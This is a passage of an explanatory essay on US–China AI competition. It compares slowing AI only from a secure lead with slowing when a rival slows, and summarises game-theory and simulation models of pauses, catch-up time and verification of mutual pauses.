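# Slowing AI only from a secure lead, compared with slowing when a rival slows

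## The two conditions and what each asks of a rival

States that compete over a dangerous technology sometimes offer to slow down if a condition is met. Two such conditions recur in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China. A state may promise to slow if its rival also slows, or once it is far enough ahead to do so safely. These promises put the rival in very different positions, and a rival that would accept one might well refuse the other. People often treat the two promises as one, and some proposals contain both.

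Both promises arise from the same predicament. A government that thinks a technology could cause a catastrophe has a reason to develop it carefully, but if it also thinks a hostile power would use the technology against it, it has a reason to develop it first. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, described Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as torn between the fear that moving too fast makes AI less safe and the fear that slowing too much could give China the advantage. According to Kumari, President Donald Trump opposed slowing because "whoever wins AI wins". Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese AI. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote his remark in *The AI Race Isn't Real* before arguing against the whole idea of a race.

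### The terms

Restraint means deliberately developing or deploying a capability more slowly than one could, or not at all. For example, a company practises restraint if it finishes a model but delays its release for six months to run safety tests.

The reciprocal condition is the rule "we slow if our rival slows". *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, formalizes this as a player who makes the safe move in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The lead condition is the rule "we slow only while we hold a secure lead". Both rules appear in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. The group suggests that if China regulates its companies in a similar way, the United States could respond in kind. If China does not, the United States could still slow for a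 while by relying on its existing lead, and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

The leader is the state ahead in the capability at issue, and the follower is the state behind. A country can lead in one capability and follow in another. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States leads in chips and the models trained on them, while China has its best chance in applications such as manufacturing.

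There are at least two ways to express a lead in time, and the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, keeps them apart. Calendar lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. If the follower reaches in October a level that the leader reached in April, the calendar lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower drew level. It can be much longer than the calendar lag, because a follower makes part of its progress by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream and so keeps pace with less effort. When the front rider stops, the shelter goes. In Gan's main example a follower six months behind on the calendar needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. (The twelve months is a judgement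 by the AI Futures Project to which Gan fits the model, so it is an assumption and nobody has measured it.)

The difference matters most once the leader stops. Just before being overtaken in Gan's example, the leader would have been at the follower's level for almost twelve months. Its calendar lag would therefore have risen from six months to nearly twelve while its catch-up time had fallen to almost nothing, so a government that tracked only the calendar lag would think its position was improving.

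A lead is secure if its holder judges that it could slow down without being overtaken. There is no agreed figure for how large that lead must be. A government that expects to spend a year on safety work before its next generation of models might want its rival to need well over a year to catch up. A more nervous government in the same position might want that to be three years.

In international relations, a security dilemma exists when one state's steps to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. For instance, a state that builds an AI to find security flaws in its own computer networks can also use it to find flaws in its rival's, so the rival has to plan for that possibility. Arbel and Tokson argue that describing AI development as a race creates a security dilemma, because each side takes the other's investment as proof of aggressive intent.

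A commitment problem arises when a promise is hard to believe because its maker will later have the power and the motive to break it. Suppose a leader that is six months ahead promises to slow down once it is twelve months ahead. By then the leader will be stronger, the follower will have less to bargain with, and the leader may want to gain another six months.

### Two states and a twelve-month threshold

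This example uses invented states and round numbers, and it comes from none of the works named above. The leader starts with a catch-up time of six months. Any state that follows the lead condition regards twelve months as secure. Suppose each state sees accurately what the other is doing, and the catch-up time stays the same if both pause. The second assumption is generous. Gan calculates that catch-up time shrinks even when both sides honour a pause, because growing stocks of chips would let a cheat move faster.

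| Rules in force | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the reciprocal condition | Both slow or both race; either is stable | Both slow or both race; either is stable |
| Both follow the lead condition | Both race | Only the leader slows, until the gap narrows |
| Leader follows the lead condition, follower the reciprocal one | Both race | Both slow; follower stays 12 months behind |
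| Leader follows the reciprocal condition, follower the lead one | Both race | Both race |

Two states that follow the reciprocal condition will stay slow if both are slow and keep racing if both are racing. The rule allows either outcome, so much depends on how they start. Two players who open with the safe move, as in *To regulate or not*, stay safe. But if one starts slow and the other fast, and each then copies the other's last move, they swap places every round and are never slow at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two AI companies. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its strategy alone.

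If both sides will slow only from a secure lead of twelve months, neither slows when the gap is six months, because the leader is below the threshold and the follower has no lead. If they keep racing at equal speed, the gap stays at six months and neither ever slows. At twelve months the leader may slow, but the follower keeps racing. If the leader then halts completely, its lead falls to eleven months after one month and it must resume. A longer pause requires a lead above the threshold. With a fifteen-month lead, for example, the leader could halt for three months. It could also set a lower threshold for resuming than for stopping, but that would let its lead fall below the level it had called secure.

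Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call a situation like this "Subversion" in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the state behind sees an opening and races. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also pauses while the follower runs, but it waits until safety research or the rival has caught up. Once the companies are level, they can both settle at a safe pace. A leader that follows the lead condition starts running again long before the two are level.

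The mixed case is the most favourable one for the lead condition. When the lead is six months, both race, the leader because its lead is below its threshold and the follower because the leader is racing. When the lead is twelve months, the leader slows, and the follower sees this and slows too. The gap then stops narrowing, so the leader has no reason to speed up again. The pause can last, but the follower stays twelve months behind throughout.

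A reciprocal pause would also keep the follower in second place, but only as far behind as it was when the two states slowed, which in this example could be six months. The follower therefore has an interest in an early bargain. A leader that insists on reaching a twelve-month lead first wants its rival to accept twice the deficit for the same pause.

### Why the two rules are not mirror images

Two states that adopt the reciprocal condition can both satisfy it at once, but at most one can satisfy the lead condition at any moment, because they cannot both be ahead. In the example, the follower would have to make up six months and then gain another twelve before it could slow, and by then its rival could not. A follower that adopted the leader's rule would race. So whenever a leader acting on the lead condition pauses and the follower pauses too, the follower must be acting on a different,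 more accommodating rule.

This asymmetry doesn't show that the lead condition is a bad rule, because the condition lets one state slow without anyone's permission. Under reciprocity, either state can block the other's restraint by refusing to slow, and a leader that waits for a stubborn rival may wait forever. ChinaTalk makes a similar case for the United States, arguing that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones slowed, so Washington could probably regulate on its own and stay ahead.

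If the lead is too short, the leader has to lengthen it before slowing down, either by developing AI faster or by holding its rival back, for example with export controls on advanced chips. In its 2026 scenarios for the US–China contest in 2028, Anthropic urged America and its allies not to make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Gan's model supports holding the rival back, at least in theory, because the follower takes longer to catch up if it does less research of its own or learns less from the leader. Developing AI faster is less certain to work because, as Arbel and Tokson point out, AI knowledge leaks and a leader's breakthrough shows everyone else what is possible. Either way, the leader does more of what the follower fears before it slows down. Under the reciprocal condition, a state can trigger its rival's slowdown only by slowing down itself.

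The lead condition also lets the leader decide how large a lead it needs, how to measure it, and whether it has reached it. In Gan's example, the same lead is six months by one definition and twelve by another, so a leader with a twelve-month rule could claim to be far short of its threshold or exactly on it. Estimates of America's actual lead over China vary as widely. The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at four to eight months, while Astral Codex Ten converts a tenfold advantage in computing power into one to two years. The follower would struggle to check any of this because, as ChinaTalk notes, leading American companies often keep their most capable models internal for months. The follower therefore cannot tell whether a leader that has not slowed honestly believes its lead is not yet safe or has no intention of slowing.

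A state that will slow if its rival does also judges for itself whether the rival has slowed. But the rival can influence that judgement, for instance by letting inspectors into its data centres. Under the lead condition, the follower can satisfy the leader only with evidence of its own weakness.

### Where each rule can fail

Reciprocity works only if somebody can verify that the two sides are matching each other and one side is willing to go first. Roussel and colleagues describe a "Trust" world in which both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, yet each fears pausing while the other races on to a risky victory. A treaty with a common starting date would remove the need for a first mover. The campaign group PauseAI calls for one in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, but its hope that China would agree depends on sufficient enforcement, which again requires verification. Fudenberg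 and Koh show that the longer a new capability stays hidden inside a company, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds. Even adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee a mutual pause, since in Gan's model mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries have accepted and paid for monitoring.

The lead condition requires a threshold that the leader will stick to and a rival that will accept being behind, but it doesn't require the rival to slow down too. The rival may not accept being behind. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* argued in *US AI 'speed debate' should overcome Cold War mentality* that slowing down to freeze an advantage "will struggle to secure equal participation and sustained trust". A follower that feels this way can race harder or steal what it cannot build. In the worst case, it may take preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack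 to stop the leader from gaining a future advantage. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state that saw its rival close to a superweapon might prefer the odds of striking at once to those of waiting.

How much these weaknesses matter is a question of fact. It depends on whether getting ahead makes a state more willing to stop or only less afraid to carry on, and on how many months a leader has once it stops. It also depends on whether the follower believes a promise that falls due only after it has grown weaker, and whether a concession from the stronger party calms it or makes it suspicious. In the Cold War, one state at times held a large lead and its rival knew it, so there is a record of what the leader did with that lead and whether its idea of "enough" changed when estimates of the rival changed. For AI, one has to establish who leads and by what measure, what American strategy documents and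 the conduct of governments and companies in 2026 have committed anyone to do, and how officials in Beijing interpret an American promise of restraint.

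## Game-theory models of whether a lead makes pausing rational

The claim that a state far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing the race comes from a mathematical model. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI and found that the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Later models keep much of this set-up but add luck, or make each state choose between racing and pausing. In some of them, a lead makes the leader more careful and the follower less so.

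### When the best team always wins

In the 2013 model, each team gets a random capability and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium.

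When everyone's capability is public, the leader's equilibrium safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − 0.4, so winning is worth at most s − 0.4 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. If the teams are bitter enemies and e is 1, letting the leader win is worth nothing, so the second team will undercut any leader whose safety is above 0.4. The leader therefore stays at 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, which reduces the risk to 20%.

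This supports the lead condition somewhat, but less than it seems to. The leader in this model always wins, so it doesn't matter how reckless the follower would have been. Armstrong and colleagues also compare teams whose leads are large or small by chance, which leaves out the risks a state runs while building its lead.

They also find that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and that knowing more about capabilities can too. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if teams don't know even their own. With five teams, the figures are 67%, 67% and 60%. When teams know just their own capability, only weak teams gamble, and they win only if their rivals are also weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader gambles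 if the second team is close behind.

That complicates the reciprocal condition, because two states can't match each other's restraint without monitoring each other. The danger comes from knowing how strong the rival is. A reciprocal pause requires knowing only whether the rival has paused, but inspectors in a data centre would probably learn both. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

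### When luck plays a part

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker state a chance of winning that depends on what they call decisiveness. At zero decisiveness the race is a coin toss. As decisiveness rises, a small advantage in performance comes closer to guaranteeing victory, until the model becomes the same as the 2013 one. Their example of low decisiveness is the atomic bomb in 1939–40, when estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from 44 tons to one pound and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending on the bomb rose steeply.

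Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only in very decisive races, which in the paper's main simulation means above a decisiveness of 6. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions to gain an edge when they discover they are close. If luck matters enough, that edge isn't worth much, and even close rivals become careful. A state that knows it is weak but doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly.

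So a large, visible gap can still reduce risk-taking in a race, even when the follower has some chance of winning. But in both this model and the earlier one, states choose how much safety to give up, whereas a government asked to pause must choose between stopping and carrying on.

### When the choice is to race or pause

Roussel and colleagues model that choice directly, which makes their model the most useful one for comparing the two conditions. They also assign catastrophe an explicit loss, which can exceed the value of a safe victory. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant domains).

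There are two states, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. (Decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula is 1/σ.) Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. An AI that escapes control costs both states C.

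The probability s that the winner avoids catastrophe is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing also gives a state a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ over a rival that pauses.

Even when both states "pause", the technology still arrives and someone still wins. With σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader wins a mutual pause 88% of the time, so a follower that agrees to one accepts probable defeat in return for the certainty that nobody will lose control.

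C can be understood through the risk of catastrophe a state would accept to avoid defeat. Suppose W is 1 and a state facing certain defeat can instead gamble between victory and catastrophe. It will take the gamble if the chance of catastrophe is at most 1/(1 + C), which is one in three when C is 2 and one in ten when C is 9.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above one of them it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the other it will pause even if its rival races. The same pair of formulas covers both states if q is the probability that the *rival* wins when both make the same choice:

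- to match a pause: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × q − 1
- to pause alone: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × q − 1

With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, these are roughly 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. The table applies them to two evenly matched states and to a leader that is 0.2 ahead.

| Lowest C at which a state pauses | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 1.6 | any C |
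| Leader, even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower, even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes that follow from these thresholds. Both states pause when C is very high ("Safe Harmony"), and both race when it is low ("Preemption"). At values in between, the outcome is either "Trust", a coordination game in which each state does what the other does, or "Subversion", in which only the leader pauses.

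Suppose both states put C at 2. If they are level, each will pause if the other does, but neither will pause alone. They are then in the Trust game, which a reciprocal promise could solve. If one is 0.2 ahead, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower will race.

If the leader pauses, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing instead of pausing too. Although 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, its expected payoff still rises from 0.12 to 0.21. When the follower races, the leader still does better by pausing, with a payoff of 0.51 compared with 0.45 if it also raced.

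A lone pause by the leader still cuts the risk of catastrophe, from 15% in a mutual race to just under 6%, because only a win by the follower is then dangerous. A mutual pause removes the risk, but two evenly matched states may fail to agree on one and race instead. An attempt at reciprocity is safer than the leader's lone pause only if they agree more than about 62% of the time. Someone who thinks Washington and Beijing are unlikely to coordinate could accept every assumption in this model and still prefer the lead condition.

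In this model, a lead cannot make restraint easier for both sides. One state's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so their values of q always add up to 1. A lead therefore raises the follower's threshold for matching a pause by as much as it lowers the leader's.

A state that starts level with its rival and tries to gain a secure lead leaves the only position in which reciprocity could have worked, then passes through a range where neither side has a reason to slow. With C at 2, the game remains a Trust game only up to a gap of about 0.03, at which the leader's chance of winning is 58%. Between gaps of about 0.03 and 0.17, the follower will no longer match a pause and the leader won't yet pause alone, so both race. The leader pauses whatever the follower does only once the gap exceeds 0.17, at which the leader's chance of winning is about 85%.

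### What would change the result

The case for the lead condition is much stronger when both states fear catastrophe more. If C is above about 4.2, the follower will match a pause however far behind it is. A leader ahead by about 0.1 or more will pause whether or not the follower does, so both states pause and neither has to trust the other. Two evenly matched states with the same fears could still get stuck in a race, because neither would pause alone unless C were above 8.9. Changing the other values can also overturn the result. The next table changes one number at a time, starting from C = 2 and the values above.

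| Change | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both pause or both race | Only the leader pauses |
| C = 1 | Both race | Both race |
| C = 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| σ = 0.2 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| W = 0.6 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 5% risk from racing | Both race | Only the leader pauses |
| 30% risk from racing | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |

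Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to make the follower pause, because a less predictable race gives it a better chance of winning without cutting corners and makes cutting them less worthwhile. Roussel and colleagues chose both values for illustration and offer no evidence for either. Whether the follower exploits the leader's pause or joins it therefore depends on which value is assumed.

The follower also joins the pause if W is below about 0.66. Setting W at 1 amounts to assuming that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reasons to doubt this. James Fearon, for example, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligent attacker, and others think espionage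 would make any advantage short-lived. A leader might also lower W by promising to share the benefits of winning, if the follower believed the promise.

The model's assumption that the race ends with the first winner probably fails if the winner's advantage is small or brief, because the loser could then finish its own system. Suppose the follower always builds one, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, whether it comes first or second. If only the leader pauses, the risk is then 15% instead of just under 6%. That is still lower than in a mutual race, where two such systems would carry a combined risk of about 28% if their failures were independent. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version of their model in which the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. The more the loser's precautions count, the less both states invest in safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own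 precautions.

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a reasonable value between the figures in several surveys of researchers. They cite median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction, surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad, and an older survey with a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. These forecasts are about how AI will turn out overall, but in the model the 15% is meant to represent the risk that a state adds by racing when it could have paused. The model assumes that the risk after a pause is zero.

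When the risk is 5%, two level states with C at 2 will race, so reciprocity fails and only a leader with a large lead pauses. At 30%, the leader is no longer willing to pause alone, even when 0.2 ahead, but the follower becomes willing to match a pause. This happens because s determines both the risk and the speed boost from racing. A state that races with 30% risk gets twice the speed boost of one that races with 15%, so it is more dangerous to pause while that state races. If the boost and the risk could vary separately, the last two rows of the table might differ considerably.

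The model also assumes that both states put the same value on C and that each knows the other's value. If the values differ, and a leader with a C of 2 is 0.2 ahead, both states pause when the follower's C is 4. A follower with a C of 1 races even when the two are level, so a reciprocal offer to pause is useless. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried about losing control, citing open letters, American polls, a Biden executive order and the new AI safety institutes. They may be right, but this evidence doesn't give a value for C, and very little of it concerns China, the follower in most American discussions.

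One-shot play is the assumption that hurts the comparison most. The reciprocal condition is a rule about responding to what a rival does, and nobody can respond in a game with a single simultaneous move. In repeated play a leader could threaten to start racing again if the follower did not pause. With C at 2 and a gap of 0.2 that would be a serious threat, since the follower's payoff is 0.12 from a mutual pause and −0.20 from a mutual race. But the leader would have to give up 0.06 of its own payoff to carry it out, because it prefers pausing alone to racing. Between level states the threat is easier to believe, as each would rather race than pause alone. (How long a leader can keep pausing while a follower races is a separate problem, which a game with one move can't address.)

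### Followers that would rather give up

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the only downside of racing is the risk of catastrophe, so a follower races even when it has almost no chance of winning. Against a leader that has paused, the follower gains about 0.09 by racing at a gap of 0.2, and only about 0.02 at a gap of 0.4. If computing power and researchers cost even a tenth of what the prize is worth, the follower would match the pause in both cases. With those costs included, a big enough lead could make the follower more willing to stop.

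Stafford and Trager (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper that uses a repeated game in which research is expensive. The leader can share some of its discoveries in return for the follower's agreement not to pursue the most powerful version of the technology. The follower wants this deal more as it falls further behind, but the leader wants it less because it will probably win anyway. When the rewards for coming first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader that waited until it felt completely secure before offering a deal might no longer want one.

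Much also depends on how capable the follower is despite being behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, models states that choose in each period whether to deploy a technology they don't yet fully understand or wait until they know more. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. If they are bitter enemies and the follower's cruder technology might still win, the follower deploys early, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. A lead could therefore be long enough to make the follower desperate but too short to make it give up, and the leader would have to judge from outside which response it had caused.

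## Models of how long a leader can afford to pause

Gan models how long a leader can stay paused by tracking capability, computing power and the gap between two states month by month. The modelled period runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through it.

Like the 12-month catch-up time, the other numbers in this model are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Gan took several from the AI Futures Project, which gave the 18 months and a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed only as an example. The percentages below depend on those inputs and on further assumptions about how risk grows, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes.

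### How six months becomes twelve

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a, and knowledge that spreads from the leader (diffusion) closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × exp(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

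Here u is the ratio, at the moment of the halt, of what the follower gains from the leader to what it gains from its own research. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader, and eventually it advances only through its own research.

The calendar lag depends on the same quantities. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at a + δG₀, so its lag is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is close to 1 if the follower learns almost nothing from the leader, and reaches 2 when diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress (u ≈ 3.9). With a six-month lag, such a follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months after the halt and the remaining 31% in the next six, by the end of which it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

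Gan inferred the 80% figure by assuming the lag and the catch-up time, then calculating how much diffusion would be consistent with both. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lag implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, a six-month lag implies 81%. If Chinese companies do most of their own research, they would therefore catch up in well under a year if the United States paused. If they learned nothing from American work, a six-month lag would give the United States six months before they caught up.

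### Slowing without stopping

A leader can also slow down without halting. If it moves at a steady speed ν, the gap tends towards (ν − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes if ν is at least a, but it eventually overtakes a slower leader unless the leader finishes first.

In the example above, that threshold is a fifth of the leader's original speed. A leader running at half speed would stay ahead indefinitely, but by the same formulas its catch-up time would gradually fall from 12 months to just under seven. Any speed below the follower's current pace shortens the catch-up time somewhat, so a state that starts with a catch-up time of 12 months and won't let it fall can't slow down at all.

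In Gan's full calibration, the threshold is even lower, at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so the leader can avoid being overtaken with only 0.86% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But at that minimum, its lead eventually shrinks to zero. If the leader uses 0.5% of its computing power for capability research and a quarter for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

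### Pausing alone and pausing together

In Gan's model, keeping a system of a given capability in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each increase in capability. Safety research reduces both risks at all later capability levels. A year of it at the ordinary rate cuts the later hazard by almost two-thirds, which is why a pause helps in the model as long as safety work continues.

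The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about how the danger ends.

| | Danger ends when the first state finishes | Both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Over the same 12 months, the follower's participation lowers the risk by only two percentage points if the first finisher ends the danger. Most of the risk in the race comes from the leader's own systems, and the leader can reduce that by itself. But if it pauses alone past month 12, the follower overtakes it. With the follower's agreement, it can pause for 24 or 36 months, and a 36-month pause lowers the risk to 2.3%.

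A state that followed the lead condition would probably not get the 29%, because that requires the leader to stay paused until the follower catches up. A leader that insisted on keeping a six-month lead would have to restart after six months.

The leader could perhaps be bolder about pausing. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed, so the leader pulls ahead again after it restarts. Even if the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month mutual pause and the leader did nothing until the pause ended, the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6. Under these assumptions, being overtaken for a while is a disaster only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

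The left-hand column depends on the first finisher being able to end the danger from both programmes, for example by using its AI to intervene defensively. Gan assumes this without deriving it. If the follower carries on to the end instead, a pause by the leader hardly helps, because the follower does safety research at half the leader's ordinary rate. If the follower matched the leader's ordinary rate, the risk after a lone pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A leader that pauses alone therefore has good reason to share its safety findings freely.

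A mutual pause has a larger advantage if AI develops more slowly. When development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the best 12-month pause by the leader alone starts at about month 15 and leaves a 49% risk. A mutual pause of 24 months leaves 26%, and one of 36 months leaves 10%.

### Domestic rules that backfire

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when AI systems are most dangerous and most useful for safety research. Its preferred rule limits the risk each company may run, as estimated by independent assessors. Another of its proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

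Gan simulated two rules, a monthly risk ceiling and a requirement to use older models. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. The world then has two highly dangerous programmes instead of one, and the follower's has had less safety research.

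Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader limits capability research to 5% of its computing power throughout and gives 25% to safety, the global risk falls to 41%. The leader can even reduce the risk without slowing down. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power at the expense of customers brings the risk down to 57%, and costs none of the lead. A government that would never slow while its rival races could still do that. (These figures also assume that the first finisher ends the danger. If it doesn't, the extra safety research leaves the risk at 99%.)

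The AI Futures Project suggests that America could speed up again if China accelerated. But the US government would have to notice in time, and staying ahead of China is hardest late in the period, when progress is fastest.

Several competing companies share America's lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with the same basic model, compares three racing companies with three that obey a common rule. When only one company slows, its rivals slow too, but by less. The common rule that suits the companies best would stretch the 18 months to 69, but that calculation leaves out foreign rivals. In the model with a follower and the same small research budget, the leader loses first place after about 14 months.

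### How much a leader can gain by holding its rival back

If 12 months isn't enough, the leader may try to lengthen the follower's catch-up time before slowing. When the catch-up time is twice the lag, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. Gan also ran larger changes through the full model, and the last column of the table below gives the risk if the leader then pauses alone for as long as it can.

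| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest lone pause | Global risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Half as much diffusion | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 18% |

The middle two rows are meant to represent restrictions on hardware, and the last represents better protection of algorithms. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a very severe restriction, adds less than six weeks. No single measure in the table would take a leader from 12 months to 18.

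That is discouraging for a state that plans to build a secure lead first, and the estimates may still be too generous. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of the measures. Gan also fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so the simulations leave out the security dilemma. The follower can't respond to export controls by putting more money into its own chips or by stealing more.

Protecting algorithms might help a leader more than the table shows. American companies are far from being able to keep a foreign government out of their systems, according to the AI Futures Project, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it almost as soon as they do. If they slowed down and used the time to improve security, America might have a larger lead when superhuman AI arrived. In that case a leader could slow down and still stay ahead, at least for a while.

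### Why a mutual pause also has a time limit

The time a cheating follower needs to catch up with a paused leader shrinks even during a mutual pause, because computing power continues to grow. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Gan uses a game between two states to estimate when this becomes too short. Each state receives 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that cheats receives 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if it is caught, because both then race. Compared with racing, pausing together gains a state 1.5 and undetected cheating gains it 2.2. Cheating therefore does no better than pausing, on average, if the chance of detection in time is at least 32%, because 0.68 × 2.2 is about 1.5.

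As the time for a response shrinks, that 32% requires more intensive monitoring, and neither state will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed cost, enough monitoring to deter cheating exceeds that limit once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after month 18.9.

That date is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both states also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can check it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The payoffs are also invented, and they imply milder risks than the rest of the model. If they are changed to match those risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower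 cheating.

In this model, a lead can help a reciprocal agreement, whereas it undermined one in Roussel and colleagues' one-shot game. The further behind the follower is, the longer the leader has to detect cheating and respond. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

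But the lead also makes agreement less attractive to the follower. The baseline assumes that each state would have half the control after a race. If the leader expected 55%, the agreement would last only until month 10.8, and at 60%, only until month 2.9. Gan varies the two effects separately, so it isn't clear whether a larger lead would lengthen or shorten an agreement.

### When drawing level isn't a defeat

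Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so a leader can let its rival catch up without losing everything. Each of two companies earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with the other's, until a disaster ends profits for both. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where 0 is a standstill and 1 is full speed.

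Two companies that are level and exactly at the safety threshold can race or move forward at the speed of safety research. If they race, their profits grow at a rate α − β, where α is the benefit of a company's own progress and β the damage from its rival's. Pacing is at least as good for them when the effective hazard of racing (the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable) is at least

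(1 − g) × (α − β)
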